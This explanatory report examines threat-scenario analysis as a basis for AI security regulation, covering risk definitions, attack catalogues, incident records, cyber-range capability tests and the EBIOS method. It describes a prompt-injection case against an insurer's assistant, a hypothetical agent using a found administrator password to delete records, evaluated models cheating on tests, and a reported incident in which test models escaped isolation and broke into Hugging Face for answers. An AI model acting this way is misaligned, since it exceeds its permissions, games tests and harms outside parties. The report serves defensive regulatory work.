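# Threat-scenario analysis as a basis for AI security regulation

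## What a threat scenario is and why regulators start from one

Threat-scenario analysis is a method for deciding which security measures a regulator should require. The analyst describes, step by step, how an attack or a failure could unfold, and then works back from the harm to the measures that would prevent it. Nuclear and vehicle regulators have built binding rules this way. The method is newer and much less settled for artificial intelligence.

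Suppose an insurance company gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox and customer files so that it can answer claimants. A fraudster submits a claim containing a line of white text on a white background, which tells the reader to attach the last fifty customer files to the reply. A human clerk would not see the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the claim, follows it, and sends out the files. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker. A regulator can go through this scenario and look for a step that a rule could block. The company could train the model to ignore such lines, but attackers will keep rewording them. It is better to block the last step, because the assistant has to read files and draft letters but doesn't need to send files outside the company on its own.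 The rule could then be that an AI system that reads text from outsiders may not send personal data outside the firm until an employee has approved it. It would be hard to derive such a specific rule from the general principle that AI should be secure.

### The basic terms

A threat is a person, group, system or event that could cause harm, in this case the fraudster. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, here the assistant's failure to separate the text it should process from the instructions it should follow. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a scenario less likely or less harmful, such as the employee's approval. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. There is always some. For example, the employee may approve the two-hundredth letter of the day without reading it.

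A threat scenario is an account of who attacks what, by which steps, and with what harm. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts more emphasis on sequence, defining a threat scenario as a set of discrete events, tied to one or more sources of threat and "partially ordered in time". The order is partial because some steps have to come before others (the fraudster must write the hidden line before sending it), while the rest can happen in any order.

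Risk is harder to pin down. The definition that matters most for this method is that of Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which the nuclear industry and its American regulator took up, as the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) records. A risk analysis, on this view, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each scenario gets one line in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole table, a set of triplets:

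R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk with the whole distribution of possible damage, and reject the common formula of probability times consequence. Take a petty fraud with a one-in-ten chance each year of costing the insurer €10,000, and a data theft with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of costing it €10 million. Both products come to €1,000 a year, so a regulator who saw only the products would have no reason to treat the two differently, even though the insurer would barely notice the first loss and might not survive the second. To keep the whole distribution, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities starting from the worst. The resulting curve shows, for any amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

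The *p* in the table is a degree of belief, which need not come from counting past events. Giving something a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. This definition suits AI because few attacks on AI systems have a record long enough to count frequencies. It also means two analysts with different information can properly assign different probabilities.

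An old complaint about such tables is that nobody can list everything. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents, said they worried less about the scenarios in it than about the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a last line to the table, "other", with its own probability. Analysts always have some evidence about that probability, because anything in the category that had already happened would have its own line. Kaplan and Garrick add that unlisted scenarios cannot settle whether to build reactors, since every alternative has them too. The argument about alternatives applies to AI without much trouble, but the argument from past experience applies poorly. Decades of reactor operation without an unlisted accident would be decent evidence that the list is nearly complete, whereas a few months' experience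 with a new kind of AI agent is very little evidence about what is missing.

### What a threat scenario is not

A threat catalogue, such as the ATLAS database kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is an ordered list of known attack types or techniques. Prompt injection is one such technique, but its entry doesn't specify a particular victim, such as an insurer, or what is at stake, such as customer files. A scenario combines techniques from the catalogue in sequence and specifies the attacker and the resulting loss.

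Foresight scenarios describe possible futures. Brookings (2020) called policymakers' habit of using fictional scenarios to predict AI's effects on security "futurethink", with tools ranging from war-gaming to science fiction. *Artificial Intelligence and New Threat Vectors* (Fitz-Gerald, Chumachenko and colleagues, 2023) is more systematic. It sorts AI-assisted disinformation into three columns (fake identities, fake information, fake behaviour), ranks the entries in each by severity, and combines entries across the columns to make scenarios. From these it draws broad trends, including weaker public institutions and lost economic opportunities. Such trends may help a government decide where to spend money and attention, but "weaker public institutions" is too broad to derive a control from. The line between foresight scenarios and threat scenarios is not sharp, though. One of the combinations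 matches a real incident, in which hackers broke into a Ukrainian news broadcast and showed a deepfake of President Zelenskiy calling for surrender. It would become a threat scenario if it also described how the hackers got in and which safeguards they bypassed.

A financial stress scenario, unlike a threat scenario, starts with the shock itself. A bank supervisor assumes a deep recession or a collapse in house prices and asks whether the bank's capital would last. The cause of the shock hardly matters, and the scenario includes no steps at which anyone could have interrupted it. Such an exercise can show that a bank would survive a week without its payment system, but not how to keep an intruder out of that system.

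### Three ways AI enters a scenario

AI can be the target, as in the insurer's case. It can also be the attacker's tool, as when a criminal clones a director's voice to order a transfer. And an AI agent can cause harm without any malicious user. For example, an agent told to finish a software migration overnight might hit a permission error, find an administrator's password in a configuration file, use it, and delete records it had no authority to touch.

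The distinction matters because the remedies differ. MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) similarly distinguishes AI as a component of a larger system, AI that augments people, and AI with agency. For components, MITRE recommends that regulators reduce vulnerabilities through industry-specific rules. Where people use AI to do harm, it recommends punishing those people and improving audit trails so that they can be found. For AI with agency, it recommends hardening critical infrastructure and enabling safe research. MITRE reasons that hostile people, with or without AI help, and hostile AI agents all break into systems using the same techniques, so defending a power station well protects it against all of them.

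MITRE's third category does not quite fit the agent with the borrowed password. One of the category's examples was Chaos-GPT, a 2023 program whose user had given it the goal of exterminating humanity, which is a case of a person misusing a tool. Hardening also helps less when the agent's owner has already given it access with valid credentials. For such agents, the scenario-writer has to replace the attacker's motive with another cause, such as a badly stated task or a permission that was too broad.

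A single incident can involve more than one case. If the fraudster had used a chatbot to write the hidden line, AI would have been both the tool and the target, and the regulator would need controls for the insurer and perhaps for the chatbot's developer.

### From a scenario to a rule

The full method has six steps:

1. Gather evidence on what attackers and AI systems have done, and on what researchers have shown to be possible.
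2. Write scenarios from that evidence, each with an actor, a target, a sequence of steps and a harm.
3. Rate them by likelihood and severity, so that effort goes to the ones that matter.
4. Derive requirements, by finding the steps at which a control would break the sequence or limit the damage.
5. Test whether firms' controls in fact do so.
6. Revise the scenarios as attackers, systems and defences change.

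The requirements can go into several kinds of instrument, including technical standards. In the EU, the important type is the harmonised standard, a European standard that standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Codes of practice and guidance are usually less binding and are quicker to change. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a system under an authority's supervision, and a scenario gives them something specific to test. Supervisors, the public authorities that check whether firms follow the rules, can also turn scenarios into tests, including controlled attacks on a bank's live systems.

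In a proposal published by the Florence School of Banking and Finance, part of the European University Institute, Vernon De Mars argues that the EU's AI Act still needs security standards and sandboxes in which to test them. De Mars argues that this work should start from risk scenarios and the current threat landscape (a survey of the threats a sector or technology faces at a given time), and draws the evidence from three 2024 reports. IBM found that average breach costs were lower at organisations that used AI and automation in their defences. Verizon found that attackers were using AI more, though not yet on an alarming scale. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, described chatbots as both targets and tools of criminals, and warned of prompt injection and data poisoning (altering training data to make the resulting model misbehave).

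These reports make a fair case that AI security deserves attention, but they give less support to the claim that regulators should start from a threat scenario. IBM's result concerns the value of AI to defenders, and firms that buy such tools may just have bigger security budgets. Verizon's result covers one period, and a rule-writer would now need newer data. Vernon De Mars does not explain how to get from a threat to a requirement. The stronger argument for starting from a scenario is practical. If drafters write a standard before they have agreed on what it should stop, they will probably fill it with the measures they already know. A scenario also gives a firm that objects to a rule a way to show that the attack is impossible on its systems, or that a cheaper control blocks the same step of the attack.

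### Other places to start

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers and policymakers start instead with a functional approach to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This means listing the activities that a security programme must perform, such as assigning responsibility and measuring and managing risks, and checking that each takes place. Good governance and protection against disloyal insiders help against attacks that nobody has imagined, which no list of scenarios is guaranteed to do. But a list of activities makes it difficult to set priorities or to judge whether it covers the threats, so the insurer could perform every activity on it and still let its assistant mail out the files.

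Another option is to assign security work to each phase of the system's life cycle, from design and data collection through training to monitoring after release. This catches problems before they are built into a finished model. But Ee and colleagues note that it can miss measures that span several phases, and that it focuses developers on their own activities even though much of the trouble comes from what outsiders do with the model.

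They value the threat-based approach because defences that look reasonable to a developer may fail against someone searching for gaps. But they also have serious reservations. The approach misses harms that involve no adversary, such as mass unemployment or the failure of a fragile system, and knowing the attacks does not by itself tell a firm what to buy. They cite a 2020 survey of security professionals at 325 enterprises, which found that 81% of the enterprises used the leading catalogue of cyberattack techniques but only 57% of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools.

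Still, Ee and colleagues put functions first mainly because the functional material was the most complete in 2023, a reason that holds only until other material catches up. Their own trial of the method is better evidence for it. They compared the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023 with a functional list, and found many promises to test models but none that explicitly tied the results to the decision to release. A scenario-writer could easily have missed that gap, because it is a problem even without an attacker. Ee and colleagues treat the two approaches as complements, which seems right because scenarios are good at showing which controls matter and how strong they must be, while functional lists are good at catching organisational duties that no single attack reveals.

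A regulator could also protect assets whatever the threat, by ranking them according to how much their loss would hurt the firm (customer data, payment systems, the trained model itself) and guarding each accordingly. This avoids guessing about attackers, but it doesn't establish how much protection is enough. Defenses that stop an amateur hacker will not stop a foreign intelligence service, so someone eventually has to specify which attackers the defenses must stop.

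### Two precedents

Nuclear regulators specify the attackers an operator must defend against in a document called a design basis threat. It describes how many attackers there are, what weapons, skills and money they have, and whether an insider helps them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its current guide to the process, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, in 2021. The state collects intelligence and screens out adversaries who lack the capability for a serious attack. It also screens out those who lack the motive, but more cautiously. When judging capability, the state must ignore the security measures already in place. Otherwise it might leave out an adversary because an existing measure stops them, and an operator might later remove that measure because nothing in the document justified it. The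 final adversary must have a credible combination of traits, rather than the worst traits of every adversary considered.

The IAEA then describes two approaches. In a performance-based system, the operator receives the design basis threat, works out attack scenarios for its own site with the regulator, designs defences against them and submits the plan for evaluation. In a prescriptive system, the regulator writes the scenarios, keeps the threat information to itself and tells operators which measures to install. The performance-based approach fits the site better but requires more expertise from both the operator and the regulator. Above some level of attacker capability, the state takes over the main responsibility from the operator. AI regulation could use such a threshold, since no insurer can be expected to repel an intelligence service alone. The IAEA also suggests a review every 12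 to 18 months, with a separate process for urgent threats. That schedule would be harder to copy because AI systems can change a good deal in that time.

Australia has declassified its design basis threat. The public text, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australian National Design Basis Threat* (2022), is five short paragraphs long. It describes armed attackers who are well resourced, willing to kill and to risk death, and equipped with firearms, explosives, drones and vehicles. Its only sentence on cyberattack requires protection but doesn't describe an attacker. An engineer can calculate how thick a wall must be from the description of the armed attackers, but can't calculate anything from the sentence on cyberattack. AI security rules risk being just as vague about the attackers they are meant to stop.

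Vehicle regulators took a simpler approach. The current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. Part A of its Annex 5 lists threats and vulnerabilities in seven groups, among them the manufacturer's servers, the vehicle's communication channels, software updates and people tricked into helping an attacker. Parts B and C pair them with mitigations. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A and implement the relevant listed mitigations, or another suitable one where a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient. If it skips part of the list, the authority must refuse approval. The authority also tests a vehicle to check that the documented measures are in place, and the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its mitigations still work.

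Annex 5 is closer to a catalogue than to a set of scenarios, because it leaves the manufacturer to connect the entries into an attack on a particular car. This makes it easy to check, but it can easily become outdated. A consolidated table of threats and mitigations was circulating by July 2017, with comments from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, according to the register of drafting papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. The annex's entries on vehicle data and code cover theft, manipulation and erasure but not poisoned training data, although cars now rely on trained models to recognise pedestrians. The regulation can still cover such an attack because, after referring to the list, it requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk" as well.

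## Gathering and updating the evidence on AI threats

Analysts who write threat scenarios use catalogues of attack types to decide which steps in an attack are possible, and records of real attacks to see which of those steps attackers have taken. Tests of what AI models can do give some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. All of this evidence becomes outdated, some of it within months, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the findings.

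### Threat catalogues

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) was an early attempt at a complete survey. It lists the assets (training data, models, tools, people) at each stage of an AI system's life, from the first business plan to the maintenance of the finished model, and matches them with threats. These include deliberate attacks, accidents, outages, natural disasters and legal problems, so scenario-writers can still use the survey to check that they have considered more than hackers. But ENISA wrote it two years before ChatGPT, when a typical AI system classified images or scored loan applications, and it doesn't cover prompt injection. ENISA added security controls in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), and its yearly survey of general cyber threats now covers AI too.

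MITRE's ATLAS is more specific and changes more often. It groups attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and then by technique (a way of achieving that goal). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. That edition also graded the evidence for each technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realised" if attackers have used it in a real incident.

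These grades help a regulator see where a scenario is weak. In the case of the insurance fraudster, suppose attackers had often hidden instructions in documents, but only researchers had ever made an assistant send out files in response. The scenario would then depend on a step that nobody had carried out in a real attack. The regulator might still want a rule against it, but would know which step the insurers would dispute.

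The same update added techniques for attacking AI agents. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Zenity presumably knows these attacks better than most regulators, but it also gains when buyers worry about them. MITRE has kept revising the catalogue, and the *ATLAS* (2026) data file has reached version 2026.07.

In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used ATLAS to study incidents around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and identified chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on to continue. Chokepoints are close to what a rule-writer needs, because a control at one of them can stop several attacks at once.

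NIST has the most careful definitions. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which they occur. It separates predictive systems, such as a fraud detector, from generative ones, such as a chatbot. It also separates direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, from indirect prompt injection, the insurance fraudster's method. An insurer that let only trusted employees use its assistant would stop direct attacks but not the fraudster's.

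OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for software developers, publishes much shorter lists that a developer can read in an afternoon. Its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or independence than its job requires. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, with risks such as hijacked goals, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. The rankings mostly reflect the judgement of the experts who compiled them, so a regulator shouldn't treat first place as proof that an attack is the most common.

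None of these catalogues records how often attacks occur. They also include only published attacks, which favours attacks that make good research papers over mundane ones, such as stealing the password of the employee who runs the AI system.

### Records of real attacks

ATT&CK, the older MITRE catalogue on which ATLAS is modelled, covers conventional cyberattacks. It gives each technique an identification number, so investigators can describe very different attacks in the same terms. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques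 and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds (560 accounts) used it to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues note that five years earlier, such a range might have pointed to a well-funded and experienced group.

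Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. An account can therefore score well above zero without any known victim. The score measures how worrying the use of the model was and doesn't predict whether the attack would work. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

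The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap is probably built into the score, since an attacker already moving around a victim's network tends to earn more points for impact. A more useful finding is that an attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so scenario-writers should be slow to assume that a complicated attack needs a highly trained attacker.

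The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, or even of the attackers whom Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to map, which favours people who did a lot and left a clear trail. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it can't serve as a denominator, but it roughly indicates how much sorting preceded the study. The sample also omits people who used another company's model and people who ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines, which a careful intelligence service might well do.

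Selection could also explain part of the rise in risk. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The study found about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in its first half, and about five for every four in its second. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a large change in six months, so some of the rise is probably real, but a regulator can learn little about attackers in general from the 56% figure.

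ENISA's yearly survey starts from incidents, and *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* analysed 4,875 of them from July 2024 to June 2025. More than three-quarters were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. Politically motivated hackers carried out most of these, but only about 2% of attacks by such hackers interrupted a service. Because these hackers announce their attacks and spies hide theirs, a simple count makes the hackers look like the main problem.

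The survey also repeats a figure that AI-supported campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. This figure depends heavily on how emails were classified as AI-supported. It might include both a criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling and one who has an agent research and write to a thousand victims. The figure also doesn't show whether more people fell for the emails.

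Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, another yearly survey, draws on cases from Verizon and many partner organisations. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the 2026 edition includes some of the results of Anthropic's study, so it is not a fully independent check on that study. A regulator who cited both as separate evidence would count some of the same accounts twice.

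Vendors' figures, including those behind the Florence School proposal, need similar care. A security company sees only its own customers, who may be richer or more worried than other firms. It can change its definitions from year to year, and it sells more when threats look worse. Counts also rise when people search harder. Epoch AI, a research institute, plotted the software flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found a huge spike when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out. The spike appeared because the organisations had been using the model to search their own software, not because the software had suddenly become worse. Epoch AI still thought it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

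Regulators need these records because often only the vendor can see the attack. They can usually rely on a vendor's account of what happened in a particular case and in what order, which is most of what they need to build a scenario, but they should put much less trust in the percentages and trends a vendor reports.

### Tests of what models can do

Attacks can be recorded only after they have happened and someone has noticed them. Capability tests are meant to show what AI models could do before attackers use them that way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must reach a goal. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need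 around 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first completion of both of its early ranges. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to be released for anyone to download. Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed it once in ten attempts (CAISI, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then described two OpenAI models breaking into a much harder network.

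| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to finish |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finishes 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | The newer Mythos Preview is the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 finishes 1 of 10 attempts |
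| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finish every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol finishes none |

In Zero Energy, AISI planted no route to the goal and installed stronger security controls. This removes an objection to the earlier tests. The designers of those networks had deliberately left a route, so a sceptic could say that the models were solving a puzzle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 1 in 20. But the 78% figure applies only to this network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

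Zero Energy also had no security team watching it. The earlier ranges likewise had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Intruders on a real company's network risk being noticed, so a noisy attack that works on a range may fail there in the first hour. After the first completion of The Last Ones in April, AISI claimed only that the model could attack small and weakly defended networks. In May it was planning to add active defences to its ranges.

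*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes networks in which AI attackers and defenders operate at the same time. It cites an earlier study of hacking contests in which attackers had no statistically detectable advantage when the defenders also used AI. It also cites a test on a real university network of 8,000 computers, where a team of AI agents outperformed nine of the ten human participants. So defenders can gain from AI too, but a regulator shouldn't count on real networks being too messy for AI attackers.

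Real software seems to be harder than a simulated company. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular gave models current commercial products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had finished Zero Energy every time, but most of the medium challenges were still too hard for it.

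Test conditions can overstate or understate the threat. Evaluators often switch off a public model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, which overstates what a criminal gets from the public product. Limiting the computing available to the model has the opposite effect, and AISI found that raising such limits increased measured capability. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a success.

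Switching off safeguards distorts the evidence less for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of these models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A scenario based on today's best closed model may therefore describe what a criminal could do without any supervision half a year from now. AISI warned, however, that the estimate might not hold for the large jumps that the leading models made in April 2026.

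### How evidence expires

AISI measured the length of its narrower cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. At the faster rate, the length would grow about sixfold in 12 months and fourteenfold in 18. The IAEA suggests those intervals between reviews of a nuclear threat assessment, and standards often take longer than that to write.

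AISI stresses that the curve is not a forecast, but the next two leading models both exceeded it. They also solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not measure them properly with that set of tests. A test that every model passes can no longer show whether the threat is growing.

Catalogues can also omit the feature that makes an attack new. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers, who were probably working for the Chinese state, had Claude carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work against 30 targets, according to VentureBeat. The group received the maximum score of 100 in the study of banned accounts, yet its ATT&CK record listed 30 techniques, fewer than the records of several low-risk accounts. The group differed from the others because it had built software around the model that let the AI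 choose each step, carry it out and decide what to do next, a feature for which ATT&CK had no technique number.

The gap affects the choice of controls. Suppose a bank's security team reviews its alerts every morning. That may be enough against a human intruder who needs several days to explore the network, but not against an agent that does it overnight. Someone who compared only the lists of techniques would see no reason to change the schedule.

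MITRE has begun to add AI threats to ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists an entry on forged audio, images and video, including cloned voices, among the changes in version 19. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20, released on 13 October, added techniques that target AI, techniques that use it, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The breach is recorded as a campaign, which is a series of actions by one attacker. Campaigns are probably better than technique entries for recording what an autonomous agent does, because an entry for a single technique can't show who or what decided on the next one.

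A harder case for the catalogues came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several of its models on hacking tasks. It had turned off the usual safeguards and put the models in an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test. They then broke into its production systems and took the solutions from a database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team also noticed the unusual activity.

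Nobody involved wanted to harm Hugging Face. The usual sources would have had trouble anticipating the incident, because ATLAS defines its tactics by what an adversary is trying to do, and studies of banned accounts don't cover a developer's own test team. A scenario-writer who began with a list of criminals, spies and disloyal employees would have missed it too. AISI disclosed a similar case, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

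The incident also gives regulators reason not to assume that a model is harmless to real companies just because it can't finish the hardest simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. During the incident, however, it had help from a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI's notice doesn't separate their contributions. Hugging Face's response is also a rare real example of the active defence that the simulations lack. The company's defenders ended the attack, but only after the models had achieved their objective.

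### Renewing the evidence

Most of what the public knows about the incident came from the two companies, and it came slowly. OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters OpenAI had still not disclosed. This was a fairly good outcome for voluntary disclosure, but the victim had already made the case public. A developer whose model broke into a company that never noticed would have much less reason to publish anything.

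A legal duty to report removes some of that discretion. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must notify its supervisor of a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, and then submit fuller reports. Whether an incident is major depends largely on its effects, such as the number of customers affected, the length of the disruption and the loss of data. If an employee spots a prompt injection just before the assistant sends out the files, the bank will probably not have to report it, although other banks could learn as much from the near miss as from a successful theft. The Act lets banks report significant threats voluntarily, but a busy security team has little to gain from the extra work.

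Under-reporting makes the record smaller and also distorts it. The number of attacks on record, *n*, depends on the number that took place, *N*, the share that someone detected, *d*, and the share of those that someone reported, *r*:

n = N × d × r

Suppose that in one year criminals carry out 1,000 frauds with cloned voices and 1,000 data thefts by prompt injection. Victims notice 90% of the frauds, because money is missing, but only 10% of the thefts, and they report a third of what they notice. A regulator who relied on these reports would count 300 frauds and 33 thefts, and would think that voice-cloning fraud was nine times as common. If firms later bought better monitoring and noticed 20% of the thefts, reported thefts would double even if the actual number stayed the same.

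Supervisors can't observe *d* directly, but they can get some idea of it from how incidents are discovered. According to VentureBeat, Gambit Security found the Mexican breach while testing new threat-hunting methods. An attack that potentially exposed the records of 195 million taxpayers was thus discovered partly by luck, which suggests that many others remain hidden. If most reports came from firms' routine monitoring, supervisors could have more confidence in the incident count.

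Firms tend to be franker with each other than with a regulator that can fine them. Banks exchange warnings through FS-ISAC, a membership organisation for the financial industry, which can spread news of an attack within hours. Much of this information stays among the members, which limits its use to rule-writers. Versioned catalogues make some of it public. ATLAS, for instance, accepts case studies from its users, and its September 2025 update included one. But the catalogue lacks whatever firms don't detect or aren't willing to disclose.

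Another way to renew the evidence is to repeat old attacks on new systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has started turning ATLAS entries into scripts that defenders can run, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. Users can swap in a different model. A regulator could ask firms to run such a script whenever they change models, to show whether a scenario still applies without waiting for a real attack.

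For this evidence to inform the rules, the scenario has to include its sources. Beside each step, a regulator can note the catalogue version, the date and type of the evidence, and the event that would prompt a review, such as a new class of incident or a model passing a test that all earlier models had failed. The Zero Energy result was an event of the second kind. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the result. An organisation that had recorded which of its assumptions depended on AI attackers being unable to break into a hardened network would know which ones to review first.

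## How a scenario is written, from attacker to harm

Catalogues and incident records supply the steps for a scenario, but an analyst still has to decide which attackers to consider, what they want, and which of their many possible routes to write down. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, publishes a complete procedure for making these choices, described in English in *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019). The method dates from 1995, according to CREOGN, a research centre of the French gendarmerie. ANSSI wrote it for individual organisations protecting themselves, but a regulator could follow the same steps for a whole sector.

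### Five workshops

The procedure has five workshops, each lasting a few hours to a few days. Executives and business staff attend most of them, and security specialists do most of the work in the fourth.

| Workshop | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and baseline | The organisation's missions, its systems and the security rules that apply to it | Five to ten assets to protect, the harms to fear and their severity, gaps in existing security |
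| 2. Attackers | The assets, and intelligence on attackers in the sector | Three to six pairs of an attacker and a goal |
| 3. Strategic scenarios | The pairs, the feared harms and a map of partners and suppliers | The riskiest partners, one to three attack paths per pair, first controls on partners |
| 4. Operational scenarios | The attack paths, existing security and a technical map of the systems | The technical steps of each path and its likelihood |
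| 5. Treatment | Both kinds of scenario and the gaps in existing security | Controls with owners and deadlines, residual risks, a plan for monitoring them |

ANSSI illustrates the procedure with a fictional vaccine manufacturer. In the first workshop, the company lists what it must protect (research, production, quality records) and what would harm it most, such as a production halt of more than a week at the peak of an epidemic. It considers attackers only later, which is sensible because a harm then gets listed even if nobody can think of a way to cause it.

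In the second workshop, the company pairs attackers with goals and compares the attackers' motivation, resources and recent activity. It keeps a competitor who wants the research data and activists who want to sabotage a vaccination campaign, and sets aside a terrorist who wants to alter the vaccines. In the third workshop, the company works out how the competitor could get the data. The competitor could break into the company directly, steal from a partner laboratory that holds part of the research, or go through the company's IT provider.

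In the fourth workshop, the team works out the technical details. It finds three methods for the direct route. One is to bribe a maintenance worker to plug a booby-trapped USB key into a research computer, which would work because maintenance staff come in after hours and nothing restricts the USB ports. In the fifth workshop, management chooses controls. The IT provider resists the measures meant for it, so the company leaves that risk high for now and considers buying a stake in the provider or replacing it.

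The third workshop produces a strategic scenario, which describes who wants what and which organisations the attack passes through. The fourth produces an operational scenario, which describes the actions on particular computers, accounts and people. ANSSI rates strategic scenarios by severity and operational ones by likelihood. The company loses the same research whichever route the competitor takes, but some routes are much easier than others.

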